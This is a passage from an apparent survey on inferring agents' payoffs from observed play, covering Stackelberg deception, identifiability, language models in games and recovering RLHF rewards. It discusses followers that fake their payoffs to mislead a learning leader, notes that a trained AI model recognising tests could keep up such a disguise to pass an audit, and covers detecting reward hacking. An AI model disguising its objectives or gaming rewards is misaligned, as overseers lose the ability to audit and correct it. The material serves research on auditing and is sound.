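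*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defender who patrols one of two conservation areas while a poacher attacks one. A type A poacher who escapes gains 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2. A type B poacher who escapes gains 1 in either area. Both types lose 1 if caught. The defender gains 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 if the poacher escapes.

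If the defender knows the poacher is type A, its best strategy is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. This makes the two areas equally attractive to the poacher. By the usual convention, the poacher breaks the tie in the defender's favor and attacks area 1. If the defender knows the poacher is type B, it splits its patrols equally, and the poacher again attacks area 1. The table shows what happens if a type A poacher pretends to be type B.

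| | Type A responds honestly | Type A imitates type B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender patrols area 1 | 75% | 50% |
| Poacher's average payoff | 0 | 1 |
| Defender's average payoff | 0.5 | 0 |

The disguise lowers the poacher's payoff while the defender is still learning. If the defender tests the poacher by patrolling area 1 in 60% of rounds, type A would prefer to attack area 1 and earn 0.6, while type B would attack area 2. To pass as type B, the poacher must attack area 2 and lose 0.2, which leaves it 0.8 worse off in each test round. It recovers this quickly once it is earning 1 per round instead of 0.

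In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) let the follower imitate any payoffs. They prove that the follower can bring about an outcome if and only if it gives the leader at least her maximin value, the most she can guarantee herself whatever the follower does. The follower can also compute suitable false payoffs efficiently. In the poaching game, the defender's maximin value is about −0.003, and the best disguise earns a type A poacher about 1.005. Imitating type B earns the poacher nearly as much.

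In other games the gain can be much larger. In an example adapted from Birmpas and colleagues, the follower chooses between a safe option worth 0.1 and a risky one that pays 1 if the leader plays down and nothing if she plays up. The leader earns 1 if she plays up and the follower takes the risk, and nothing otherwise. If she knows these payoffs, she plays up 90% of the time, the most she can while still getting the follower to take the risk, and the follower earns 0.1 on average. If the follower acts as though the safe option were worth 0.99, she can play up only 1% of the time. The follower then earns 0.99 on average, and the leader's average falls from 0.9 to 0.01.

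The theorem also implies that the follower gains nothing from a disguise in a strictly zero-sum game, because any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin value gives the follower no more than it would have earned honestly. This is reassuring for a player trying to learn about its opponent, but it does not protect an outside auditor, since an agent may benefit from passing the audit even if it gains nothing in the game.

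A learning agent's behaviour can also mislead an observer when another player has manipulated the agent. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) analyses a leader who exploits a follower that favours actions with high optimistic payoff estimates. The leader first makes one action pay well, then switches to a strategy that benefits from the follower's continued use of that action. In games that meet certain conditions, the leader earns more this way than she would by committing openly to her best strategy. An observer who assumed the follower was already responding optimally would overestimate how much it gained from that action.

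### What more data can reveal

If a type A poacher always responds exactly as type B would, both types produce every possible log with the same probability, so no statistical test can distinguish them. Estimates of the strategies, and of the set of payoffs that would explain them, still become more accurate as the log grows, but that set may not contain the poacher's real payoffs.

Checking that the responses are consistent does not solve the problem, because Birmpas and colleagues show that any outcome the follower can bring about with arbitrary responses is also possible with responses that fit a single payoff table. The follower therefore doesn't need to threaten the worst possible response to every strategy except the one it wants the leader to choose, which might give it away because real payoffs may never produce such a pattern. The observer also can't count on the follower eventually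 dropping the disguise, since the poacher earns its extra payoff while continuing to act as type B.

The leader can do better by choosing a policy that makes the disguise worse for the follower than honesty. In Gan and colleagues' solution to the poaching game, the defender responds to an apparent type B by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B attacks area 2. A type A poacher posing as type B would also have to attack area 2 and would lose about 1/3 per round, so it prefers to respond honestly. If the two types are equally common, the defender earns 0.2475 on average, compared with 0 if it ignores the possibility of deception. However, the defender must know the possible types in advance, and when there are many types, even approximating the best such policy is NP-hard in general.

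Information from outside the log can also help. The regret calculation is valid for any given cost, whatever the seller's motives, so a regulator who learned that the simulated seller's cost was 0.1 could show from the existing log that its regret was high. Hartline and colleagues suggest that when a platform supplies the pricing algorithm and sellers enter their costs, the regulator could require prices to be competitive at those costs. For a trained AI model that can recognise tests, the evidence would have to come from its training or its internals, or from situations in which keeping up the disguise substantially lowers its true payoff.

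## Predicting play against new opponents

An observer can predict more of the same play by copying the strategies in the log. An inferred objective is useful only if it also predicts what the agent will do when something changes, such as its opponent. That prediction depends on the agent's payoffs for outcomes that the original players may rarely or never have produced.

### From payoff error to predicted play

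Suppose that every entry of the inferred payoff matrix Q̂ is within ε of the true entry in Q. Any Nash equilibrium of the inferred game is then a 2ε-approximate equilibrium of the true game. To see why, note that a player's average payoff is a weighted average of entries, so for any pair of strategies it differs by at most ε between the two games. Let (μ̂, ν̂) be an equilibrium of the inferred game, and let μ be any other strategy for the row player. Then

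μᵀQν̂ ≤ μᵀQ̂ν̂ + ε ≤ μ̂ᵀQ̂ν̂ + ε ≤ μ̂ᵀQν̂ + 2ε

The middle step holds because μ̂ is a best reply to ν̂ in the inferred game, and each change of matrix lowers the payoff by at most ε. The same argument works for the column player. In an infinite-horizon game with known transitions and discount factor γ, the errors add up over the rounds, and the bound on the loss becomes 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 2.

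The guarantee limits how much a player would lose, but not how differently it would act. Suppose two actions earn 0.01 and −0.01, and the observer infers 0 for both. Under the inferred payoffs, a player could take the worse action every time. That would lose it only 0.02, but a player facing the true payoffs would never do it.

For a noisy player with temperature τ facing a known opponent, an error of ε in the payoffs shifts the log-ratio of two actions by up to 2ε/τ. With two actions, ε = 0.05 and τ = 1, the predicted probabilities are off by at most 2.5 percentage points. With τ = 0.1, an action that the observer expects half the time might be played 73% of the time. Predicting a careful player's choices therefore requires much more accurate payoffs than predicting a careless one's.

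An accurate estimate of the feasible set does not meet the condition of this result, because it does not identify the true payoff within the set. In the attacker's game with payoffs between −1 and 1, exact Nash play is consistent with target values of 1 and 0.5, and also with −1 and −0.5. An observer who knew this set perfectly but chose the negative pair would predict the wrong target against every defender except the one in the log.

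Payoff entries that the observed play doesn't constrain cause the same problem. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the observer fills in 0 for such an entry, the error can be as large as 1. The guarantee then limits a player's gain from switching strategies to 2, but no player could gain more than that anyway.

### Inferred rewards that fail with different players

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) show how this happens in practice in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method infers each player's reward separately, treating the other players' observed behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. For one-shot games, they prove that strategies learned this way form an approximate equilibrium of the true game, even if the inferred payoffs are inaccurate. However, this result only covers the learned players playing one another.

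The method was tested on the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a junction. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the one who goes straight earns 1 and the other loses 1. If both swerve they earn nothing, and if both go straight they each lose 10. The observer saw an equilibrium in which one driver always swerved and the other always went straight. For the driver who swerved, the method inferred a payoff of 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever the other driver did. These payoffs explain the observed play perfectly. But they also predict that this driver would swerve against an opponent who swerves, when it would earn more by going straight.

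Fu and colleagues propose a stricter standard, player-agnostic rationality. The best payoff available under the inferred reward must be within ε of the best available under the true reward, whatever strategies the other players use. Taken literally, this is too weak. If swerving is really worth 1 and going straight is worth 0 against any opponent, swapping those values leaves the best payoff unchanged but makes going straight the best action. A safer test would measure how much a player would lose, under its true reward, by following the inferred one.

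The auction experiment shows when an inferred reward transfers to new opponents. Four simulated bidders competed in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The observer inferred one bidder's reward, and the other three were then replaced by bidders who valued the item less. The table gives the bidder's average payoff in equilibrium, except in the second row, where the bidder kept its old strategy.

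| How the bidder chose its bids | Original opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Using its true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copying its old strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Using a neural network's inferred reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Using an inferred valuation of the item | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network could represent almost any reward, and with new opponents it did no better than copying. The successful version had to infer only how much the bidder valued the item, and took the rest of the reward from the auction's rules, which stayed the same when the opponents changed. Its success with new opponents therefore relied on knowledge that did not come from the bids, and would have been less reliable if the bidder had also wanted, for example, to keep the item from a rival.

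### Games A and B against new opponents

An observer who lacks such knowledge can look for play against other opponents. No log of play against a 50–50 opponent can distinguish game A from game B. The table shows how much play against other opponents can help, giving each game's predictions at a temperature of 1.

| How often the opponent plays left | Top in Game A | Top in Game B |
|---|---|---|
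| Never | 60% | 84% |
| 25% | 60% | 74% |
| 50% (the log) | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Always | 60% | 30% |

A slightly different opponent changes the predictions very little. If the opponent played left 55% of the time, Game B would predict that the agent plays top 57% of the time, so an observer who had chosen the wrong game would hardly notice.

A short experiment with an opponent who always plays left can distinguish the two games. Telling a 0.60 probability of top from a 0.30 probability, with a 5% chance of error each way, takes 28 rounds (a standard approximation gives about 27). The observer concludes that the game is A if top appears at least 13 times, and B otherwise. With an opponent who always plays right, the same test takes about 35 rounds.

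Estimating the payoffs takes more rounds than choosing between two candidate games. Adding any multiple of the difference between Games A and B to Game A leaves the original play unchanged. If the true game is B, the multiple is 1, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.33 after 28 rounds. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 1,200 rounds.

All this assumes that the row player knows it has a new opponent and responds by the logit formula at the same temperature. If it is playing Game B but keeps mixing 60–40 out of habit, the observer will conclude that it is playing Game A. A change of temperature does less harm, because against an opponent who always plays left, the row player still plays top more than half the time in Game A and less than half the time in Game B at any positive temperature. But at a higher temperature the probability of top moves towards 50% in both games, and 28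 rounds are no longer enough to distinguish them.

### Which opponents the data cover

The observer can sometimes predict play against a new opponent without working out the payoffs. In the QRE equations, a row player's log-ratios depend linearly on the opponent's strategy, and "always right" equals twice the 50–50 strategy minus "always left". In Game B, the log-ratios are 0.405 against the 50–50 opponent and −0.845 against the one who always plays left. The log-ratio against an opponent who always plays right is therefore 2 × 0.405 + 0.845 = 1.655, which means the row player plays top 84% of the time, as in the table.

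The same calculation works for any new opponent whose strategy is a linear combination of strategies in the data. If the opponent has n actions, n linearly independent strategies cover every possible opponent. Without other information, the row player's choices don't constrain how it would respond to an opponent outside the span of the observed strategies. Nearly identical strategies are again of little use. To predict play against "always left" from opponents who play left 50% and 52% of the time, the observer must take 25 times the log-ratio for the 52% opponent minus 24 times the log-ratio for the 50% opponent, which magnifies sampling errors about 35-fold.

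Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for single agents in multi-step problems. Their experts share a reward and follow entropy-regularised policies in different environments. Suppose there are two environments with S states. For each action, the observer computes I − γT in each environment, where T contains the action's next-state probabilities, and places the two matrices side by side. The observer then stacks these pairs for all actions into one matrix. The two experts' policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2S − 1.

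Predicting behaviour in a third environment requires less than identifying the reward. It is possible if and only if observing an expert in that environment would add no information about the reward, because every reward that fits the existing data then leads to the same behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues express this as a second rank condition, which the observer can check before seeing anyone act in the new environment.

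When part of the environment is beyond the agent's control, the condition for predicting its behaviour can hold even if the condition for identifying its reward fails. In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid while a random wind pushed it. A reward that depends only on the wind direction never affects what the agent does, so no number of experts could identify the full reward. But four experts, each in a different wind pattern, were enough to predict the best behaviour in any other wind pattern. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. Two experts, in environments where random productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, were still enough to predict the best behaviour when the standard deviation was 0.6.

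Here the opponent's strategy serves as the environment. Any part of an agent's payoff that depends only on what its opponent does corresponds to the hidden reward for wind. Predicting the agent's choices doesn't require knowing this part, but an auditor needs it to work out which outcomes the agent would try to bring about if it could influence its opponent.

### Choosing the opponents

When observers can choose whom the agent plays, they can look for the most informative opponents. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, do this in Stackelberg games with a noisy follower. They use Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probabilities of the observed choices respond to an unknown quantity, here the follower's costs. In each round, the leader picks the action with the most Fisher information according to its current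 estimate of those costs, then updates the estimate.

For the unknown multiple in Game B, the calculation gives 0.33 units of information per round against an opponent who always plays left, 0.21 against one who always plays right, and exactly zero against one who plays 50–50. The log came from equilibrium play against this 50–50 opponent, the least informative one the observer could have chosen.

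Chen and colleagues prove that the leader's estimates approach the truth and that the errors are normally distributed in the long run. They also give a version for a leader that incurs losses by experimenting, in which the leader puts less weight on information as the game goes on. However, their proofs assume that every leader action can distinguish every pair of possible costs. Games A and B violate this assumption when the opponent mixes 50–50.

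*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) calculates how many experiments a leader needs to learn a follower's payoffs. The follower sees the leader's strategy before replying, so it always notices a change. It replies with logit noise of known temperature. If the leader has m actions and can see the exact probability of each reply, it can learn all the follower's payoffs by playing m linearly independent strategies, except for amounts that depend only on the leader's action. This number does not depend on how many actions the follower has.

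If the leader sees only one reply per round, it needs of order

m · log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

rounds to bring the average payoff error down to ετ. Here n is the number of follower actions and ρ is the smallest probability of any reply. With ten actions each, ρ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 760,000 rounds before constants. In simulations, the leader learned more by repeating ten strategies many times than by spreading the same number of rounds over as many as 10,000 strategies.

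The method learns from the follower's mistakes, so it works poorly when the follower makes hardly any. Wu and colleagues suggest that when nearly all replies to a strategy are the same, the leader should replace it with a half-and-half mixture of that strategy and a random one. This helped in their simulations, but the results still got worse as the follower became more rational.

The 2ε guarantee does not apply when a leader with slightly inaccurate payoffs faces a perfectly rational follower, because a tiny error can change which reply is best for the follower. In the poaching game, for example, the defender's best patrol leaves the poacher exactly indifferent and relies on a tie-break. The leader can protect itself by shifting its strategy slightly towards one that makes the reply it wants clearly better than the others. Suppose that, under the inferred payoffs, the leader can make any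 chosen reply best by a margin of at least σ, and that the errors in those payoffs add up to at most ε. If σ is more than 5ε, the leader loses at most 6ε/(σ − 2ε) compared with knowing the payoffs. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, that is 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Experiments on hidden game-playing programs

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such experiments help when language models design them. The benchmark contains 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker and the tank game RoboCode. Language models wrote the programs for earlier tournaments. In each of five rounds, the model under test sees the hidden program play 20 sampled opponents. The model can also write up to five opponents, called probes, to draw out informative behaviour. It then submits a program meant to behave like the hidden one.

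The score measures how much the two programs' actions differ in new matches, from 0 (identical) to 1 (the largest possible difference). The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance between a simple starter program and the hidden one. Rahmani and colleagues also ran four of the models without probes.

| Model | Average distance with probes | Without probes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
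| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Probes helped in 16 of the 20 pairings of model and game, but only DeepSeek gained much on average. The quality of the experiments seems to explain part of the difference. GPT-5 wrote probes that survived long enough to lead the hidden program into varied situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often submitted probes that stood still. Careful analysis also mattered, as GPT-5.5 reduced the average distance from 0.12 to 0.08 when it used more reasoning effort with the same tools.

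The recovered programs were accurate enough to help models beat the hidden programs. In 540 tournaments, five models wrote strategies to beat 20 of the hidden programs. All five won more often when they had the recovered code than when they knew only the rules, and more often still when they had the real code. The models that did worst with only the rules gained the most.

These results are about recovering a policy, not an objective. The hidden programs also follow fixed rules. They can react to an opponent's moves during a match, but they do not learn from the match, hide their strategy or respond to being tested. The Games A and B experiment requires an agent that works out a new best response, which a fixed program may not do.

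### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

So far, the observer has known what the agent believes about its situation but not what it wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the opposite case. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their consequences and the utility the agent is maximising, but does not know the causal model the agent uses to predict what would happen in a new environment.

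They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where it trained. The environment then changes so that some variable Z always takes the value z. The observer can rule out a decision e if there is an alternative d that the agent would prefer under every causal model consistent with the data. Let Y be the utility, between 0 and 1, and let c be what the agent sees before deciding. Write P_d and E_d for probabilities and averages in the training environment when the agent chooses d. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out e if and only if, for some d,

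E_d[Y | c, z] · P_d(c, z) / (P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)) > (E_e[Y | c, z] · P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z)) / (P_e(c, z) + 1 − P_e(z))

The left side is the lowest utility that the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the highest it could expect from e. If the agent sees nothing before deciding and the utility is either 0 or 1, the condition simplifies to

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_e(z, Y = 0) > 1

The data show what happens when Z takes the value z naturally. The agent might believe that in all other cases, forcing Z to z would make d fail and e succeed. So if Z is equally likely to be z under both decisions, the condition can hold only if z occurs more than half the time in training.

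One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are at level 1. All of these patients recover with treatment 1, and half recover with treatment 0. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. One causal model that fits the data implies that treatment 1 would work for 80% of them and treatment 0 for 20%. Another implies that treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The observer cannot tell which model the AI believes, and so cannot predict its choice.

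The preference gap is how much more utility the AI expects from one treatment than from the other. Its lowest possible value is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these values were positive. The table shows how they change under other assumptions.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap, 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, 0 over 1 |
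|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs about training are exactly right | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs are off by at most 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It maximises a proxy for the observed utility | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of the new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure has changed in some unknown way | −1 | −1 |

The figures for slightly wrong beliefs come from a random search, which can miss the extremes. If the AI's probabilities for each treatment can be off by the full 0.1, the lowest gaps are −0.6 and −0.9. The proxy row assumes that whenever the observed outcome is good, the proxy is also good at least 90% of the time. If no connection between the two is known, both gaps fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the data can't be used to predict what the AI would do.

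An agent may also fail to notice small differences in utility. If it reliably prefers the better decision only when the difference is more than λ, the observer cannot rule anything out unless the lowest gap exceeds λ. However, Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds become tighter if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has fixed some of the variables, or if the observer knows part of the causal structure and can assume that the agent knows it too.

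## What has been learned from trained AI systems

Most of these results assume that the observer has only a log of play. Someone examining a trained model often has access to the model itself, so they can read its action probabilities and test it in any situation. This access removes some of the observer's problems, but the payoffs are still ambiguous, the temperature is still unknown, and misspecification is still a risk.

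### What access to the model changes

Suppose the attacker and defender are small neural networks that output probabilities for left and right, and that they have settled into the QRE with τ = 1. The examiner follows the same four steps as the observer.

The examiner can carry out the first step, recording actions, by setting off the alarm and observing what each network does, even if the alarm never rings in ordinary play. But if it never rang during training either, training had little chance to shape how the networks respond to it. Their response may depend more on how they happen to generalise than on what training rewarded.

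The second step no longer involves counting, because the networks would output the probabilities directly, 0.5217 for the attacker going left and 0.6377 for the defender guarding left. The QRE equations then give target values within 0.01 of the true 2 and 1. By comparison, the estimates of the left target's value from two logs of 1,000 rounds were 2.00 and 2.52. The examiner can also read the probability of an action too rare to appear in any log.

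Assuming exact Nash play causes problems when researchers infer an agent's objective from its network's exact action probabilities. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities with the logit formula, which never gives exactly zero. Every action therefore counts as used, and the Nash assumption would require all of them to have the same expected payoff.

The third step still requires a model of how the players choose. Knowing the sampling temperature that a developer set for a language model is not enough to determine τ, the temperature in that choice model. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) points out that a fitted noise level mixes the sampling temperature with the language model's own preferences. The examiner can undo the sampling temperature and recover the network's raw scores, but those scores are payoffs multiplied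 by an unknown factor. An exception is an agent trained to convergence with an entropy bonus of known size, because that size is τ, but a developer who knows the bonus usually knows the reward too.

Exact probabilities make the model easier to test, because if there are more equations than unknowns and no payoffs satisfy them all, sampling error can't be the reason.

In the last step, probabilities of exactly 60% and 50% still fit both Game A and Game B. Even if the examiner changes the opponent, a network that has finished training will keep mixing 60–40 unless it can observe its opponent and has learned to adapt.

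### When the actions are texts

A language model acts by writing text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 possible 20-token replies, so nobody can write down a payoff for each. Researchers either sort the replies into a few choices or train a second network to score any text.

If a model answers with a single letter, the examiner can look up the probability of each letter. These probabilities are harder to interpret when the model writes out its reasoning first, as many do, because the answer is almost settled by the end of the reasoning. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found that the probability of the chosen action was close to 1 after reasoning, so it was a poor guide to the agent's uncertainty. They counted actions over repeated runs instead.

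The relevant probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. In practice the examiner has to estimate it by sampling, so the estimate has sampling error. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) reports a margin of error of about nine percentage points for a single decision problem with 120 replies from a commercial model, and 4.5 points with 480 replies from a model run on local hardware.

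When the agent is a language model, the prompt serves as the state. An examiner who infers payoffs from one wording of the prompt has tested only that wording, and the number of possible wordings is practically unlimited.

### Language models in competitive games

Three recent experiments had language models play competitive games with known payoffs and checked whether an equilibrium described the models' play. This tests the assumption an observer would use to infer payoffs, but none of the experiments inferred payoffs or compared its errors with the theoretical sample bounds, and none used the strongest models of late 2026.

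**Matching pennies.** Foster had six models play a game in which Row wants to match Column (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right) and Column wants to avoid a match. Row's prize for matching on Top is k times a base amount, where k is 2, 4 or 8. In equilibrium, Row chooses Top half the time whatever k is, because that mix keeps Column indifferent and Column's prizes don't depend on k. Column chooses Left with probability 1/k.

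With reasoning switched on and k = 8, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time as Row, as did people in an earlier laboratory experiment. An observer who assumed Nash play would infer that Column gains at least 19 times as much from avoiding a match on Bottom as from avoiding one on Top, although the two gains are equal. Row also favours Top in a QRE as Top's prize grows, so this result counts against Nash play but not against noisy play.

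The effects of presentation are harder to reconcile with either. When k is 2, the game is symmetric, and the three models that Foster ran locally chose whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 1,432 of 1,440 replies as Row. Half the prompts listed Top first, so the combined log shows Top about 50% of the time, as in equilibrium. An observer with that log would see a player mixing perfectly between two equally good actions, although the player hardly mixes at all on any single prompt. In another condition, without reasoning, Gemma 4 chose Left in 2.5% to 97.5% of replies, depending on which letters stood for the actions and the order in which they were listed. A payoff that depends only on the game's outcome cannot explain this.

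The models also had trouble carrying out a mixed strategy. When the prompt only told them to choose one option with a given probability, reasoning models almost always picked the more likely one. A random-number tool cut Claude Haiku 5.5's average error in this task from 16.8 percentage points to 2.1. But in the game, some models rarely used the tool. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies that Foster read, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. Its choices therefore reflect both the payoffs and its failure to randomise.

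In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 decisions from six of OpenAI's GPT-5-series models. The models played twelve games that people had already played in a laboratory, each with two actions per player. For each pairing and game, they chose the noise level that made the logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) fit best.

The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed play and the fitted QRE was 0.243 for pairs of models and 0.0093 for people. At those rates, it would take about 12 rounds of the models' play, or about 320 rounds of people's play, to favour the observed frequencies over the QRE by 20 to 1 on average. Some of this gap may arise because the human figures average over many individuals, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same choice. Zhao and colleagues' own equilibrium concept, which lets players'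 choices be correlated, reduced the models' divergence by only 3%. All these figures come from the same data used to fit the parameters, so they don't measure how well either concept predicts new play.

An observer who had to infer the payoffs would not have noticed the poor fit, because when each player has only two actions, some set of payoffs will fit almost any play.

The models came much closer to equilibrium in a three-action game with a single pure equilibrium, where three pairings played that equilibrium 98–99% of the time. But when players stick to one action, an observer can infer only inequalities between their payoffs, so this was also the game where the models' choices revealed least about their payoffs.

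**Bluffing.** Pechon-Elkins and Chun analysed 1,855 games among seven older AI models. In one type of game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. They fitted a logit model to part of the data and used it to predict whether players with low numbers would bluff in the rest. The table shows the geometric mean of the probabilities that each method gave to the players' actual choices.

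| Model | Bluff rate | One fixed bluff rate | Logit QRE | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 54% | 50% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 54% | 51% | 50% |

The QRE did no better than a coin flip, and worse than assuming that each model bluffs at a constant rate. The payoffs in the fitted formula came from an earlier description of the game and differed from those the models were playing for, so the failure may be due to those payoffs rather than the QRE. Too little data was probably not the cause, since 18 games were enough to estimate the noise with little bias in simulations where the formula was right.

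GPT-4o-mini's bluffing depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It bluffed with low numbers 8% of the time when the prompt told a story about claims and bluffs, and 65–67% of the time when the prompt described the same rules formally or minimally. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58–59% of the time under all three prompts. An observer would infer very different payoffs for GPT-4o-mini from the story prompt than from the other two, with no obvious reason to prefer either set of payoffs.

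Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found a more basic problem with their log. A limit on reply length had left Kimi K2 with no answer in 99.5% of its bluffing rounds, and the software had recorded a default move each time. In an auction game, the default was to bid half the item's value, which is the equilibrium bid, so Kimi K2 appeared to bid perfectly even though it had given no usable answer in 89% of the rounds.

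*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can appear to play equilibria in famous games because it has memorised which action goes with each game's name. Such a model's choices would reflect textbook recommendations rather than its own objective. Models may do better where they can learn from experience. A survey, *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025), cites a 2024 experiment in which models used past data to bid in auctions and often approached a Nash equilibrium.

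### Recovering a reward that the researchers know

None of these games shows whether an inferred objective is correct. Researchers can test that only with an agent whose training reward they know, and the available tests involve a single model with no opponent.

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model, itself trained on people's preferences, scores the language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the trained model close to the original one. If training reaches its optimum, the reward for response y to prompt x is

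R(x, y) = β · log(π_trained(y|x) / π_original(y|x)) + c(x)

This is the QRE equation with β as the temperature and the original model as the starting point. If training made response A eight times as likely and response B half as likely, the reward for A is higher than B's by β · log 16, or about 2.8β. The examiner can't determine c(x), which depends only on the prompt, and so can't tell from the model's behaviour whether it would rather receive one prompt than another. In games, the same was true of any part of the reward that depended only on the opponent's action.

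Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, recover rewards of this kind without reading any probabilities. They show a network five responses, one from the trained model and four from the original, and train it to pick out the trained model's response. The score the network learns to give each response is the estimated reward, but its scale is unknown because they leave β out of the fit. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between estimated and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the estimated and true rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84–88% of the time.

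They also varied the amount of data, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to checking a theoretical rate.

| Pairs of responses | Rank correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 |
| 25,000 | 0.87 |
| 50,000 | 0.89 |
| 100,000 | 0.89 |

If sampling error were the only source of error in the estimates, going from 5,000 pairs to 100,000 should have raised the correlation to roughly 0.98. Something else seems to limit it. A larger network didn't help either. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the limit is how much information the responses contain. Training may also have stopped short of its optimum, in which case the equation is slightly wrong.

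Even so, the estimated rewards were good enough to reproduce the models' behaviour, which was again easier to match than the reward itself. Beigi and colleagues trained new models on the estimated rewards, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' responses to those of the originals 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The estimated reward can also help detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut such as padding its answers. Beigi and colleagues split the reward into interpretable components and looked for those that were unusually active in known examples of hacking. These components scored a hacked response above a normal one 86–91% of the time, compared with 68–72% for the original reward and 58–79% for simple rules such as checking length. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it is meant to find,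 so it is less useful against shortcuts that nobody has yet noticed.

*Insights from the Inverse* (2024) reconstructed training rewards with a different method, which looks for a reward that separates the trained model's outputs from the alternatives by the widest margin. The recovered rewards captured the aims of the training, but the paper reports that more than one reward could explain the outputs.

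### Weighing one value against another

When no one knows the true objective, researchers can still fit a structured model of it. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a psychological model of polite speech. In their scenarios, someone asks for an opinion on, say, a cake that deserves one to five stars, and the language model picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". The fitted formula makes the probability of a reply proportional to

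exp(α · (ω₁ · information + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · appearance))

where "appearance" measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants others to see. The weights ω are shares of a whole, which fixes their scale and allows the noise, 1/α, to be estimated alongside them. Virk and colleagues fixed the length of the weight vector for the same reason.

The fitted weights changed in sensible directions. Models with a small reasoning budget projected more concern for information than models without one, and prompting a model to make someone feel good reduced that concern. In smaller models that Murthy and colleagues trained themselves, feedback data that emphasised truthfulness led to a higher weight on information, although the choice of starting model seemed to matter more. On held-out responses, the fitted values had an average squared error of 0.03,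 a modest improvement on the 0.06 for values chosen at random. There were no true weights to compare them with. Because the prompt changes the weights, they describe a model under particular instructions rather than a fixed set of values.

### What internal evidence adds

When an agent makes a bad move, it may have a different goal from the one the observer assumes, or it may be mistaken about its situation. The observer often can't tell which from behaviour alone. Bellot and colleagues showed that unknown beliefs can make an agent's choices unpredictable even when its goal is known. An examiner with access to a model's internals can try to read its beliefs from them.

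Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in 300 grids with walls, with ten attempts at each grid. The share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest. They then trained a probe, a small network that takes the model's internal activations as input, to reconstruct the map of the grid. The probe usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but got many walls wrong.

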